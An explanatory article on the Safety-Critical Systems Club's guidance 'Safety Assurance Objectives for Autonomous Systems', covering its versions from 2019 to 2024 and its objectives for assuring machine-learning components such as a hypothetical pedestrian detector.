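# Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems: the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group and its guidance

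## The working group and the four versions of its guidance

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* is a free guidance document for people who have to show that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a diagnostic system, is safe enough to use. The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group, a volunteer group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club in the United Kingdom, wrote the guidance, published it in 2019 and revised it in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Most of the text consists of numbered objectives, which are outcomes that a developer should be able to support with evidence. The guidance focuses on the parts of a system that come from machine learning.

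The club is a professional network for people who work on systems whose failure can injure or kill. It dates from 1991 and brings together engineers from many industries, academics, tool suppliers and safety regulators. It runs seminars, publishes a newsletter and a journal, and holds a symposium every February. It has no regulatory power, so developers follow its guidance by choice. The SCSC Newsletter (2025) reported in February that the club had extended its remit to any computer-based system or service that could cause harm. It did so after the Post Office Horizon affair, in which the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters over shortfalls linked to faulty software.

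### Assurance cases and learned behaviour

The guidance is meant to support assurance cases. An assurance case is a claim that a system has some property, together with the argument and evidence for that claim. When the property is safety, as in "this car is acceptably safe on these roads", it is usually called a safety case. Regulators in many industries require one, according to version 3 of the guidance (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022).

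For conventional software, much of the evidence comes from traceability. Engineers write down what the system must do, divide that into requirements for each component, write code for each requirement and test the code against it. A reviewer can then trace a hazard to the code that guards against it, or trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

Machine learning breaks this chain. The developer of a tumour classifier collects labelled scans and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit the labels. Nobody writes a requirement describing what a malignant growth looks like, and no line of code corresponds to one. The data set does much of the specification's job, so the reviewer now has to check, as they once did for the written requirements, whether the data is complete, whether it is correct, and whether it describes the conditions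 the system will meet in use.

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018), the paper that introduced the group, illustrates the difficulty with an invented medical example. A neural network analyses a patient's scan and gives one of three answers: take another image, start a treatment with unpleasant side effects, or all clear. The system has no safe default, whereas a train can often stop when something goes wrong. A needless second scan worries a healthy patient and delays treatment for a sick one, and the other two answers do more obvious harm if wrong.

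They sorted the problems by how near a solution seemed. Checking that the hospital's scans resemble the ones used in development looked close to solvable, since it only requires comparing two statistical distributions. Independent testing looked harder. A second team should check the network with its own data, but nobody had settled how separate the two teams and their data had to be. Testers of ordinary software also look for typical mistakes, such as arithmetic overflow, but the three authors knew of no accepted list of such mistakes for neural networks. They thought statistical testing was very unlikely to give enough confidence for vehicles with many passengers, because it would take so much data.

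Unpredictable behaviour in AI can't be the root of these difficulties, because they remained even though Alexander and his co-authors assumed a network that stays fixed after training and so gives the same answer to the same scan every time. At a club seminar in October 2025, Mathias Verbeke of KU Leuven said that traditional safety methods struggle with AI's non-deterministic behaviour, according to The SCSC Newsletter's *Seminar* (2026). He also said that developers cannot put every possible scenario into the training data, and that a model gets worse as the world drifts away from the data it learned from. These two points fit the example from Alexander and his co-authors better.

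### Origins and terms of reference

The same paper is the best evidence for the group's age. It has a 2017 copyright date and says that the club "has established" the group, so the group existed by 2017 and was probably new then. The paper cites recent developments as reasons for starting it. A Tesla crash in May 2016 had shown the public one risk of sharing control between driver and car, DeepMind's use of patient data at the Royal Free Hospital in London had caused controversy, and some manufacturers had begun working with regulators to get their products approved.

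Members of the group had also seen earlier initiatives fail, often "drowning in a mire of complexity or vague generality", and they adopted a set of principles to avoid this. The guidance would state what a developer has to show but leave the method open, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. It would not impose a development process, and it would cover security and ethics only where they affect safety. Where it called for something that nobody could yet do, the group would say so. Above all, the guidance would not repeat established practice. It therefore says little about brakes, wiring or staff competence, because the group assumes that existing standards and the developer's own safety management already cover them.

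The following year, Rob Alexander of the University of York turned these intentions into terms of reference in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (Alexander, 2018). The group was to produce and maintain guidance that applies across industries, work out which current or emerging standards it could and should influence, and decide how to deal with other public groups doing similar work. The argument for cross-industry guidance was that the underlying problems look much alike in cars, aircraft and hospitals, even though the standards differ.

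Anyone could join the working group. Alexander encouraged members to belong to the club but did not require it. In practice, joining meant signing up to a mailing list and accepting that contributions would become public. The group planned to meet three or four times a year and publish an update each year in time for the February symposium. The guidance was designed as a stopgap, and the group would continue until it was no longer needed, which Alexander expected to happen when formal standards caught up.

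The working group declined to define "autonomous", and versions 1 to 3 all give the same reason: people can usually tell whether a particular system is autonomous, a general definition is hard to find, and arguments about it are long and teach little. The 2018 paper more bluntly calls the distinction between autonomous and automatic systems "not useful" and is concerned instead with systems for which a convincing safety argument is currently hard to make. By that criterion, the systems of interest change as assurance methods improve.

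The refusal to define "autonomous" matters little to a developer, because a network that finds pedestrians in camera images needs the same kind of evidence whether or not the car counts as autonomous. It would matter more to a regulator who wanted to make the guidance compulsory, who would first have to say which products it covers.

### Versions 1 and 2

Version 1, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and eighteen other contributors, 2019), came out at the February 2019 symposium as publication SCSC-153. The group planned to look at a system on three levels but filled in only the lowest, the computation, which consists of a learned algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. The chapters for the other two levels were placeholders. The group wanted comments on one level before it developed all three, and it thought outsiders would find the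 computation easiest to engage with.

The working group labelled the result a "draft for discussion" and acknowledged that the objectives came from theory and that nobody had yet used them in practice. The group judged that a safety argument would need to meet the objectives, but that meeting them would not be enough, because a sound classifier can still be part of a badly designed car.

Version 2, SCSC-153A (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2020), followed a year later and added the missing objectives for the autonomy architecture, meaning the parts that connect a computation to the rest of the system and cope with its faults, and for the platform, meaning the whole car or diagnostic application. With these additions the document grew from 66 pages to 112. The group's draft leaflet for this version, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*,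 gives the total as 45 objectives.

Version 1 called the top level "system". The group renamed it because people use "autonomous system" both for a complete car and for a single component inside it. The group also moved the objectives on adaptation (changes to an algorithm after it enters use) from the computation level to the autonomy architecture level.

The wording of every computation objective also changed. For example, "Data should be acquired and controlled appropriately" became "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately". The group said that the intent was the same, but the new form reads as a claim that is either true or false of a given project, so a developer can use it directly in an assurance case and attach evidence to it.

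Version 2 still did not distinguish between a system that might bruise someone and one that might kill a hundred people, though the group suggested it might add this distinction later. Nobody had yet applied the objectives to an entire autonomous system, either.

### Version 3

The group kept to the plan for yearly updates for only one year. Version 3, SCSC-153B, appeared in February 2022, two years after version 2. By then, people had applied version 2 to a number of projects. The group sorted the changes in version 3 by origin: experience from those projects, new research, and a list of known issues in version 2.

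Two years of use on projects produced the smallest edits. The group clarified objective PLT1-2, at the platform level, which now reads "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." This made the next objective, PLT1-3, unnecessary, so the group deleted it and also clarified some terms. Though modest, these changes show that users were reading the objectives closely enough to find one of them redundant.

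To cover new research, the group added over twenty references and expanded its discussions of fourteen objectives. It also added tables that match its objectives to AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning, and ALTAI, a checklist for trustworthy AI.

The known issues mattered more. Version 2 was based on the assumption that developers train an algorithm on a fixed set of examples, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by acting and collecting rewards. Version 3 added material on reinforcement learning and reworded objective ARC1-2 to refer only to "training inputs", which a reinforcement learner also has, instead of "training, test and verification data". Version 3 also introduced tailoring, which means adjusting effort and evidence to how much harm a failure could do. It contains a general discussion and a worked example with two grades of severity, for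 the computation level only.

Version 3 made one further change that the group's own list omits. Version 2 let a developer argue, with evidence, that an objective "need not be considered" for a particular application. Version 3 lets the developer argue only that superficial coverage is enough. So although version 3 made the depth of treatment adjustable, it also made it harder to leave an objective out altogether.

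### Version 4

The Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue dates version 4, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), to 2 February 2024, and the club's newsletters list it as publication SCSC-153C. The abstract repeats the statement of aims and scope from version 3, so the purpose and intended readers stayed the same.

The only change documented in the club's records is the removal of appendices that, in earlier versions, compared the objectives with other guidance to check for omissions. The group moved these comparisons into a separate paper, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), because it judged that they had served their purpose and that confidence in the objectives had been established. The paper matches version 3, and the group does not intend to update it when the other documents change, though members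 will continue to scan new standards informally. This makes the guidance easier to maintain, but the published comparisons will become outdated, and readers of version 4 will have to consult the separate paper for part of the case supporting it.

### The contributors

The University of York's repository credits version 1 to 21 people (Alexander, Ashmore and colleagues, 2019) and version 2 to 18 (Alexander, Asgari and colleagues, 2020). Twelve people appear on both lists. The version 1 record has two alphabetical runs of names, the first of twelve and the second of nine, and the first run contains exactly the twelve people who returned for version 2. Under the terms of reference, each report lists current participants, previous participants and reviewers separately, so the second run probably consists of people who reviewed version 1 or had already left. That would put the core of the working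 group at about a dozen people. The counts may be slightly low, because contributors could ask to stay off the list. Version 3 names its contributors in an appendix.

The group's leaflet describes its volunteers as specialists from industry, government agencies and academia. Alexander of the University of York, Rob Ashmore of Dstl (the Ministry of Defence's research arm) and Andrew Banks of the engineering firm Frazer-Nash wrote the 2018 paper. Jane Fenn of the defence manufacturer BAE Systems joined the list for version 2. Under the terms of reference, members are responsible for making sure that their employers support the work, and the published guidance carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the employers.

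Alexander wrote the terms of reference and handled requests to join, and the University of York names him as the group's leader. By February 2025, Philippa Ryan was the lead. She had contributed to the first two versions of the guidance, and her contact address was at the safety consultancy Adelard.

### The group since 2024

The club launched a second group, on safe AI, at its symposium in February 2024, the same month as version 4. Its leader, Alan Simpson, had contributed to version 1. The February 2025 newsletter still listed two groups, with a promise that they would work closely together. By May, The SCSC Newsletter (2025) had a single entry, "Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems", with Simpson as lead and Ryan as the contact for the older group. The entry describes the new group as building on earlier work that "culminated" in version 4, which suggests that the earlier work was finished.

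Other evidence also supports this, though none of it is strong. A short list of working-group meetings for October and November 2025 has five entries, none for this group. Versions had appeared every two years since 2020, so a fifth would have been due at the February 2026 symposium. The draft programme for that symposium, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *SSS26 Programme Draft V45*, made AI and autonomy a main theme and named other working groups as active, but it mentioned no new version of the guidance.

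In May 2026, the Safety Critical Systems Club's web page for the group used the wider name, *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, and still listed Ryan as the contact. It also still presented version 3 as the group's guidance, more than two years after version 4, so a developer who started from that page would have found the older document.

Formal standards have not caught up in the way Alexander's terms of reference envisaged. The SCSC Newsletter reported that participants at the October 2025 seminar expected clarity on AI regulation and standards to take another three or four years, and that an audience member said aviation still had no recognised way to certify AI for safety-critical use.

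## How the objectives are organised, from the whole system to its parts

Each objective in the guidance states an outcome, such as "The behaviour of the platform is verified". The objectives are grouped by level, then by projection. A level is a scale at which to look at the system, from the entire product down to one learned algorithm and the hardware that runs it. A projection is a point of view within a level, which the working group used to help it find objectives. In an objective's code, such as COM1-4, the letters give the level, the first digit the projection, and the last digit the objective's place in that projection's list.

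### Three levels and twelve projections

A platform can contain several autonomy architectures, each of which can contain several computations. Version 3 of the guidance gives two examples. In the first, a self-driving car is the platform and its route planner is a computation. The autonomy architecture between them includes health checks on the sensors and a sanity check on each route, which might reject one that goes the wrong way down a one-way street. In the second, a classifier that labels an image as benign or malignant is a computation in a diagnostic application. The architecture around it checks that the image is intact and may compare the answers of several classifiers. The platform also includes the scanner, the patient records and the network, most of which are conventional engineering.

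Work at the platform level mostly concerns requirements, meaning what the product should and should not do. Work at the computation level usually aims to prevent faults, and work at the autonomy architecture level aims to tolerate those that remain.

| Level | In the car | In the diagnostic application | Projections, with number of objectives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The car | The application | Behavioural specification (5), interacting items (3), people (4), environment (2) | 14 |
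| Autonomy architecture | Sensor health checks, route sanity checks | Image integrity checks, multiple classifiers | Tolerance (5), information provision (4), adaptation (2) | 11 |
| Computation | Route planning | Image classification | Experience (4), task (7), algorithm (4), software (2), hardware (2) | 19 |

Most of the names are self-explanatory. "Experience" covers the data or simulated environment an algorithm learns from, and "task" covers how well the algorithm has to perform.

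The projections overlap, and the group attaches little importance to the boundaries between them. Lane markings, for example, could be classed as part of the environment or as an interacting item, and the group thinks that arguing at length over the choice should make no real difference to an assurance case. An objective can also apply outside the projection that lists it.

Version 3 has 44 objectives. The group left a blank entry in place of the deleted PLT1-3, so the later objectives kept their codes. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's catalogue entry for version 4 contains no count and no mention of new or deleted objectives, so that version's total is uncertain.

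Each entry begins with the objective, followed by a discussion of how the outcome contributes to safety and some examples of ways to achieve at least part of it. The group included the examples to show that the objective is feasible. They are not binding, and the group does not necessarily prefer them to other methods. Developers can rearrange the objectives to suit their architecture or departments, but the group expects them to produce evidence for each one.

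### The platform level

The platform projections start with the product and work outwards to things its developer controls less. Suppose a company builds a car that drives itself on motorways and sometimes asks the person in the driving seat to take over.

Under PLT1-1, the company has to justify using autonomy at all. The group considers the techniques immature and sees a strong safety argument for using conventional engineering wherever it is adequate. The company first has to identify where it relies on machine learning, either by tagging requirements from the top down or by flagging components from the bottom up. It might then argue that nobody can write conventional code that recognises vehicles and debris well enough in camera images. It could not make that argument for a rule that locks the doors above a certain speed.

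PLT1-2 requires a definition of acceptably safe behaviour for this car on these roads. Traditional hazard analysis can help, but the group suggests applying it to the vehicle's behaviour, such as stopping too late, rather than to a component's, such as applying the brakes too late. The harm from a late stop also depends on what is in front of the car, so the company needs some reason to believe it has identified the situations that matter.

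The definition may also have to include a safe state, in which the platform can remain for a long time. For a car, this would probably mean stopping somewhere safe, since stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing would endanger its passengers. The company therefore has to work out where the car can stop and how it will get there from wherever the problem starts.

PLT1-4 extends safe behaviour to faults, failures, and foreseeable misuse and abuse. The group combines these because a fault can lead to misuse, as when a driver works around a broken feature to finish a journey. Current safety-related systems often depend on a person to deal with several faults at once. Autonomy changes that person's role, so the car may have to handle more combinations of faults alone. The company could list the minimum equipment the car needs, monitor its condition, and make sure the car can still reach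 a safe state when any of it fails.

Misuse is harder to define, because a person who acts against the automation is sometimes right. In the group's example, aircraft software blocked the engine thrust reversers although the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway and people died. The group suggests looking for attempts to make the platform break its safety requirements, and it finds requirements about what the platform should not do especially useful.

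Under PLT1-5, the company then has to verify that the car meets these requirements. The group expects testing to start in simulation and on closed roads and progress gradually. In simulation, the company can test a brake failure at full speed without risking anyone's life. But learned systems have often exploited flaws in simulators, so the company also has to show that its simulator resembles the real road closely enough.

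PLT1-6 covers monitoring in use, including monitoring for new cyber threats. If the car leaves the conditions the company designed it for, it has to head for a safe state or return to those conditions at once. If cars leave those conditions routinely, the company needs to change something more basic, such as the requirements, the assumptions behind its tests or the training of operators. A fleet may cover millions of miles a day, so the company can't analyse every sensor reading and has to explain which data it will examine and why. It could sample cars at random or favour those that have been to unusual places. Comparing cars can also help, because strange behaviour in only a few may point to an attack.

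#### Interacting items

Interacting items are things outside the platform that are meant to work with it, such as map services, maintenance equipment and other cars from the same manufacturer. The company has to identify the ones that affect safety (PLT2-1) and show that the platform stays safe both when they work as designed (PLT2-2) and when they are missing or unreliable (PLT2-3). A technician who forgets to take the car out of its maintenance configuration could cause an accident even though no component is faulty.

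Other cars in the same fleet are easy to overlook because each is a separate platform. If they all run the same software, one hidden flaw could affect every car at once. Releasing an update gradually reduces that risk, but it leaves some cars running older software with known faults. For cars from other manufacturers, a regulator could collect technical details and test the vehicles together in simulation. The group doubts that regulators would always take on this work and suggests manufacturers could instead treat each other's cars as unpredictable.

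#### People

PLT3-1 requires the safety-related demands on people to be reasonable. The group would accept heavier demands on trained and certified staff than on the public. This limits how the company can satisfy PLT1-2. If the car's only response to a sensor failure is to hand control to someone who has been reading for an hour, the demand on that person is probably unreasonable, though the same handover might be acceptable for an alert test driver.

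The other objectives about people cover interfaces (PLT3-2), training for users and maintainers (PLT3-3) and protection from people who want to cause harm (PLT3-4). A car's movement is part of its interface, along with its screens and buttons, because pedestrians use it to judge what the car will do. Several small updates can make training out of date even if none would justify a new course by itself, so the group suggests retraining at set intervals or when the combined changes pass a threshold. It warns that companies may want to skip retraining to save money. PLT3-4 covers hacking and physical interference, such as cyclists positioning themselves to influence a car's path or owners modifying their vehicles.

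#### Environment

The environment consists of things that neither the developer nor the operator controls. PLT4-1 requires the company to identify and understand the parts that matter for safety, which can be difficult. For example, a car may carry several kinds of sensor so that it stays safe if one fails, but some of them may not work in fog. The car may still be safe in fog, but one further failure could make it unsafe.

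Under PLT4-2, the platform has to maintain situational awareness. The car has to detect what is around it and predict both the likely and the worst-case behaviour of those things. It also has to detect conditions such as a wet road, which lengthens braking distances. When its information is uncertain, it can use its sensors differently to gather more, or slow down to make a mistake less harmful. The task is easier for the diagnostic application, because its surroundings are mainly data, such as the type of scanner, the date of the image and the patient's current medication.

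### Coverage of the lifecycle

The group did not want to tie developers to one process, so it did not arrange the objectives by stage of development. AMLAS, by contrast, follows six stages from scoping to deployment. A team that works in stages has to gather the relevant objectives from different levels, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Objectives that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|
| Data collection | COM1-1 (acquisition and control), COM1-2 (pre-processing), COM1-3 (whether the data captures the required behaviour) |
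| Training | COM3-1 (choice of algorithm), COM3-2 (typical errors), COM4-1 and COM5-1 (software and hardware standards) |
| Verification | COM2-1 to COM2-7 (requirements, performance and testing), PLT1-5 (the whole platform) |
| Operation | COM1-4 (distribution shift), ARC1-1 to ARC1-5 (tolerating faults), PLT1-6 (monitoring), PLT4-2 (situational awareness) |
| Updates | ARC2-2 (information for maintenance), ARC3-1 and ARC3-2 (control of adaptations), PLT3-3 (retraining people) |
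| Incident investigation | COM3-4 (support from the algorithm), ARC2-3 (preserving records) |

Arranging the objectives by level helps with work that starts long before the stage it serves. Incident investigation (COM3-4) comes last in the table, but the group points out that having to reconstruct anything from the past 30 days may lead to a different algorithm than having to reconstruct the past 30 seconds. Developers therefore have to know which they want before they choose an algorithm.

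Disposal is the only stage with almost no coverage. The group mentions it in the description of the people projection, but none of the 44 objectives does.

### Tailoring

Tailoring starts from criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. In version 3 of the club's guidance, the group asks developers to assign and justify a separate criticality level for each computation, autonomy architecture and platform. For example, a route planner might be less critical than the car if a reliable check rejects its dangerous routes. The group considers it highly unusual for a computation to be more critical than the architecture that contains it.

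DO-178C, the aviation software standard, removes some objectives for less critical software, while IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, varies the techniques according to criticality. The group decided that all of its objectives apply at every level of criticality and that only the effort and the amount of evidence should change. It bases this decision on how it derived the objectives and on its comparisons with other guidance. The comparisons support the decision only weakly, because a topic can appear in every other document and still matter little for a minor component.

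In the illustrative scheme for the computation level, "Basic" is for cases where a failure would have little consequence, for example because a highly reliable subsystem monitors the computation. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. Objective COM2-6 covers the test environment, such as a simulator. At Basic, the developer verifies the environment (checks that it works as its designers intended) and protects it from accidental changes. At Very High, the developer also validates it (checks that it represents the real world well enough), puts it under configuration control and protects it from unauthorised changes.

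For COM4-1, on software standards, the scheme uses DO-178C levels, with Level D or similar for Basic and Level A or similar for Very High. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, and Level D is for software whose failure would have minor effects. COM4-1 applies at both grades, but a developer working to Level D can omit many of DO-178C's own objectives, so the scheme's rule against dropping objectives is less strict than it looks.

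COM5-1 works in much the same way, using the equivalent hardware standard, DO-254. The other seventeen computation objectives have checklists, which together contain 22 activities at Basic and 79 at Very High. Each of these objectives has at least one activity at Basic.

The group put the scheme in an appendix because it has less confidence in the scheme than in the objectives. That caution seems justified, judging by objective COM2-6. The main discussion of the objective calls for validation and configuration management without limiting either to critical systems, but the scheme omits both at Basic. A developer who followed only the appendix could therefore test a component in a simulator that nobody had compared with the real world.

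Where no established scheme exists, the group recommends that developers record any plausible technique they decided not to use and explain why. For a highly critical system, the reasons would have to be very strong.

### "Appropriate" and "suitable"

The guidance depends heavily on words that developers have to interpret. Twelve of the 44 objectives contain "appropriate", "suitable" or a close variant such as "appropriately". The Safety Critical Systems Club describes the group's use of such terms as occasional, and says it allows the guidance to fit any industry, development process or style of safety argument. Developers have to describe and justify their interpretation of each term.

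COM2-5 requires "an appropriate level of coverage" in testing. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, a tester can measure how many branches the test data reaches. For a neural network, the tester might look at which combinations of neurons become active. In reinforcement learning, the tester can count the pairs of situation and action that the algorithm has tried. The objective's general wording is useful because no single percentage would make sense for all of these, and a figure that suited today's neural networks might not suit later ones.

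The drawback is that two companies can both claim to meet COM2-6 on very different grounds. One may have compared its simulator with months of driving data, while the other may have asked two engineers whether its simulator looked realistic. A buyer or regulator would have to read both justifications to tell the difference. Writing the objectives as statements of fact does not solve this, because "The test environment is appropriate" is neither true nor false until someone says what counts as appropriate.

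Other documents are firmer. The University of York's SACE guidance, on the safety of autonomous systems in complex environments, marks each required element with "shall" and recommends the working group's guidance as a complement. ALTAI, the checklist for trustworthy AI, includes a question about whether a system has a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation where one is needed. Answers to a question like that are easier to compare, but a company could fit a stop button to its motorway car, answer yes, and still leave passengers stranded in the fast lane. PLT1-2 is vaguer, but it covers the actual danger of the car stopping in the wrong place.

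The loose wording is probably the better choice for voluntary guidance that has to cover both cars and hospitals. But it works only if an independent reviewer reads the justifications and can reject them, and the guidance does not provide one. An industry could reduce the problem by agreeing on its own definitions, for instance by publishing the road situations that any "appropriate" test of a motorway car must include.

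### Exclusions

The group largely leaves legal compliance to developers' normal practice. Version 2 of its guidance explicitly assumes that developers will identify the relevant legal requirements and show that they meet them. The group does not advise on when to approach a regulator or what to discuss, because certification differs too much between industries, but it expects the objectives to inform those discussions.

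The group also leaves out staff competence, so no objective covers the knowledge of the engineers who choose a platform's data and algorithms. PLT3-3 covers training only for the people who use and maintain the platform.

Ethics is also outside the scope, along with effects on employment and democracy. The group does mention fairness under COM2-3, as an aspect of an algorithm's performance that a developer may need to measure. The exclusion is hardest to maintain at PLT1-2, because "acceptably safe" implies a decision about how much risk to impose on passengers and on other road users, who never agreed to it. Weighing the risks of operation against its benefits is not one of the objectives, although the group expects the evidence from them to help. A company therefore has to write down what it considers acceptable under PLT1-2, but find its reasons in the law, its regulator's requirements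 or its own ethical review.

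## What the guidance asks of machine-learning components

Suppose a company is building a car that drives itself in towns. The car needs a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks the people in camera images. The objectives and the advice on meeting them come from version 3 of the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, but the group does not work through such a case, so the company's images and figures are hypothetical.

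### Training data as a specification

The company trains the detector on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. These images take the place of written requirements, so a reviewer who wants to know whether the detector should find a child half hidden by a parked car has to check whether the images include such children and whether someone marked them. The first three computation objectives therefore concern the data.

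COM1-1 requires the company to acquire and control its data appropriately. It would document how it collected the images, in what weather and with which cameras, and protect them from accidental or unauthorised changes. Labels can also be uncertain. The group asks whether someone walking next to a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and labellers may disagree. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) cites the crash as a notable accident.

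Someone may also have poisoned data from an outside supplier by adding a few malicious samples that make the trained network misbehave on a particular cue. The group suggests techniques such as checksums, which can show that a file arrived unaltered but can't reveal malicious samples that were already in the supplier's original file.

COM1-2 covers pre-processing. A script that shrinks every image to save memory could make distant pedestrians unrecognisable, and the network would then learn from blurred shapes labelled as pedestrians. Such scripts are usually conventional software, so conventional assurance methods can be used for them.

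Under COM1-3, the data has to capture the behaviour that the company wants from this detector. The group recommends starting with exploratory analysis: plotting the data, picking out typical samples and outliers, and discussing the results with domain experts. The company might discover that its 200,000 images include only eleven wheelchair users. Data from elsewhere can sometimes help. The group suggests that a system for recognising British road signs may become more robust if it also trains on foreign ones.

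Exploratory analysis mostly finds gaps that people think to look for, so the guidance also has to cover cases where a car encounters something new.

### Distribution shift and single unfamiliar inputs

COM1-4 requires protection against distribution shift, a meaningful difference between the inputs a component receives in use and those used to develop it. The inputs may change, as when electric scooters become common. The correct output for a given input may also change. For example, if shops start putting life-size cardboard figures on the pavement, a human shape no longer reliably indicates a person.

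Statistical tests can mislead here. The group gives the example of a set of values spread symmetrically around zero, where reversing every sign leaves the distribution looking the same but gives each value the opposite meaning. In other cases, researchers have found statistical differences between training and test data that had no discernible effect on performance.

ARC1-2, at the autonomy architecture level, deals with individual inputs: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This differs from COM1-4. Suppose the company corrects its shortage of wheelchair users by adding synthetic images until wheelchair users make up a fifth of the pedestrians in the training data. They are much rarer on the road, so the distribution has shifted, as the company intended, but the detector may still handle every image well. Conversely, one person carrying a mattress will not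 noticeably change the statistics of a million images, but the car still has to cope with that person.

### Checking whether an input is familiar

The simplest check the group describes stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the development data, and accepts any input whose features all fall within those ranges. Suppose the company summarises each image with two features, brightness and snow cover, and has collected images only on snowy days and on nights without snow.

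| Images | Brightness (0–100) | Snow cover (%) | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, snowy days | 60–90 | 70–100 | |
| Training images, nights without snow | 5–20 | 0–10 | |
| Stored bounds | 5–90 | 0–100 | |
| New image, snowy night | 12 | 85 | Accepted |
| New image, very bright snowy day | 92 | 80 | Rejected |

The check gets both new images wrong. It accepts the snowy night because each value is within bounds, although the company has no images of snow in the dark. It rejects the bright day, which closely resembles many training images, because the brightness is two points too high.

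The company could widen the bounds, but then it has to justify the margin, and the group warns that repeated extensions could widen them without limit. It could also search for large empty regions inside the bounds. Some of these are harmless, as in the group's example of an iris data set with no very wide, very short petals, which do not occur in nature. Snowy nights do occur, so the company needs people who know the roads to tell it which gaps matter.

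Measuring the distance to the nearest development sample works better here. The snowy night is at least 48 units from any training image, while the bright day may be only 2 units away, so a threshold of 10 would separate them correctly. But the result depends on the scale. If the company measured brightness from 0 to 1, the distance for the snowy night could fall to 0.48, and it would fall within the same threshold. The group suggests setting the threshold from the typical distances between neighbouring samples, or by expert judgement.

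Another option is to train a classifier to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The company already has familiar examples but would have to generate unfamiliar ones, and the classifier may miss kinds of unfamiliar input that the company didn't generate. A third method uses an ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starting points. Their answers tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so a difference is a warning. An ensemble needs more computing power than one network, and its networks can still all give the same wrong answer.

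The group listed these methods in early 2022. Researchers have proposed many others since, but the company would still have to show that the method it chose catches the inputs that matter on its roads. Real images also have far more than two features. The minimum and maximum check would accept almost anything if applied to raw pixels, because nearly every pixel takes nearly every value across a large data set.

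Once the check has flagged an image, the architecture has to respond. The group's options include reusing the last good input, switching to another sensor, substituting the closest familiar input, and declaring the output invalid. Some of these are poorly suited to a pedestrian detector. For example, replacing an image of a snowy night with the most similar training image would make the detector report the people in the training image instead of those in the current scene.

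### Performance and test coverage

COM2-3 requires the company to measure performance objectively. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. If 10 of 1,000 image patches contain a pedestrian, a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" is 99% accurate. Its recall, the share of pedestrians it finds, is zero, which reveals the fault.

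Good recall on the company's own images is not enough either. The detector may have learned a shortcut, such as looking for zebra crossings because most people in the training images were standing on one. The group recommends using an entirely independent data set for at least part of the measurement, despite the cost. Adversarial inputs, which contain changes too small for a person to notice, can also make a network confidently give the wrong answer, even if it scores well on the usual measures.

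COM2-5 concerns how much testing is enough. For conventional software, a tester can measure which statements and branches the tests have executed, and so find behaviour that nobody has tried. A typical neural network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single photograph may execute all of its code. Counting the neurons that the tests activate helps, but the group does not consider it equivalent to code coverage. Unlike a branch, which an engineer usually writes for a reason that a reviewer can check, a neuron has no assigned purpose, and activating it once shows little about the other images that activate it.

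The group therefore also wants coverage of the inputs. The company could list four kinds of weather, three kinds of road and three levels of traffic, which gives 36 combinations. It could test every pair of conditions at least once with as few as 12 of those combinations. But this coverage depends on the list, which would miss snowy nights unless someone included lighting.

Considering what a component should not detect is an easy way to find powerful tests. For example, the group suggests testing a pedestrian detector with images that should count as containing pedestrians, images that might, and images that definitely should not. The last set could include statues, coats on a rack and people on advertising posters. Mistaking a poster for a pedestrian could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, which is a nuisance in town and dangerous on a fast road.

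### Explanations and incident records

Objective COM3-3 is that the algorithm's behaviour is explainable. Anyone with the network's parameters can follow the arithmetic behind an answer, but this does not show why the network usually gives good answers. The group distinguishes explaining a single output from explaining behaviour in general. For a single output, the company could highlight the pixels that most influenced the detector. Even many such explanations would not explain the detector's general behaviour, because a small change to an image can have a disproportionate effect on the result.

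In 2022 the group found less research on general explanations than on explanations of single outputs. Researchers have since done far more work on what the parts of a network do, but an assessor still can't expect a complete account of a large network. The group also says explainability can conflict with performance, since an algorithm simple enough to explain may not detect pedestrians well enough.

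Explanations can also change the system they describe. The group imagines a diagnostic system that reads doctors' notes and reacts strongly to the word "unusual". Doctors who learn this from an explanation may write their notes differently, which would cause distribution shift.

COM3-4 and ARC2-3 cover the records that investigators need after an incident. The company has to store enough to reconstruct what the detector did, including any random choices. It can rehearse by treating each problem found during testing as an incident and checking whether the records would have been enough to explain it. Knowing that an incident happened is harder. If the car forces a cyclist to swerve into a wall and drives on undamaged, its crash sensors may register nothing. The group therefore expects regular analysis of the logs, and a trade-off between how much data the car records and how long it keeps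 that data.

### Software libraries and pre-trained models

The company will probably build the detector with open-source machine-learning libraries, which are rarely written to safety standards. Faults in these libraries are hard to spot because training involves chance, so incorrect code can appear to work. Safety engineers often isolate software of unknown quality and check everything that goes in and out. The group thinks this will not work for machine-learning libraries because the rest of the software depends on them too heavily.

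Under COM4-1, the company could instead gather evidence for the parts of the library it uses, or compare the results of independently written libraries. It could also explore designs with the library and then rewrite the chosen one to a proper standard. Rewriting is practical for a small detector but would be a huge amount of work for a large modern model.

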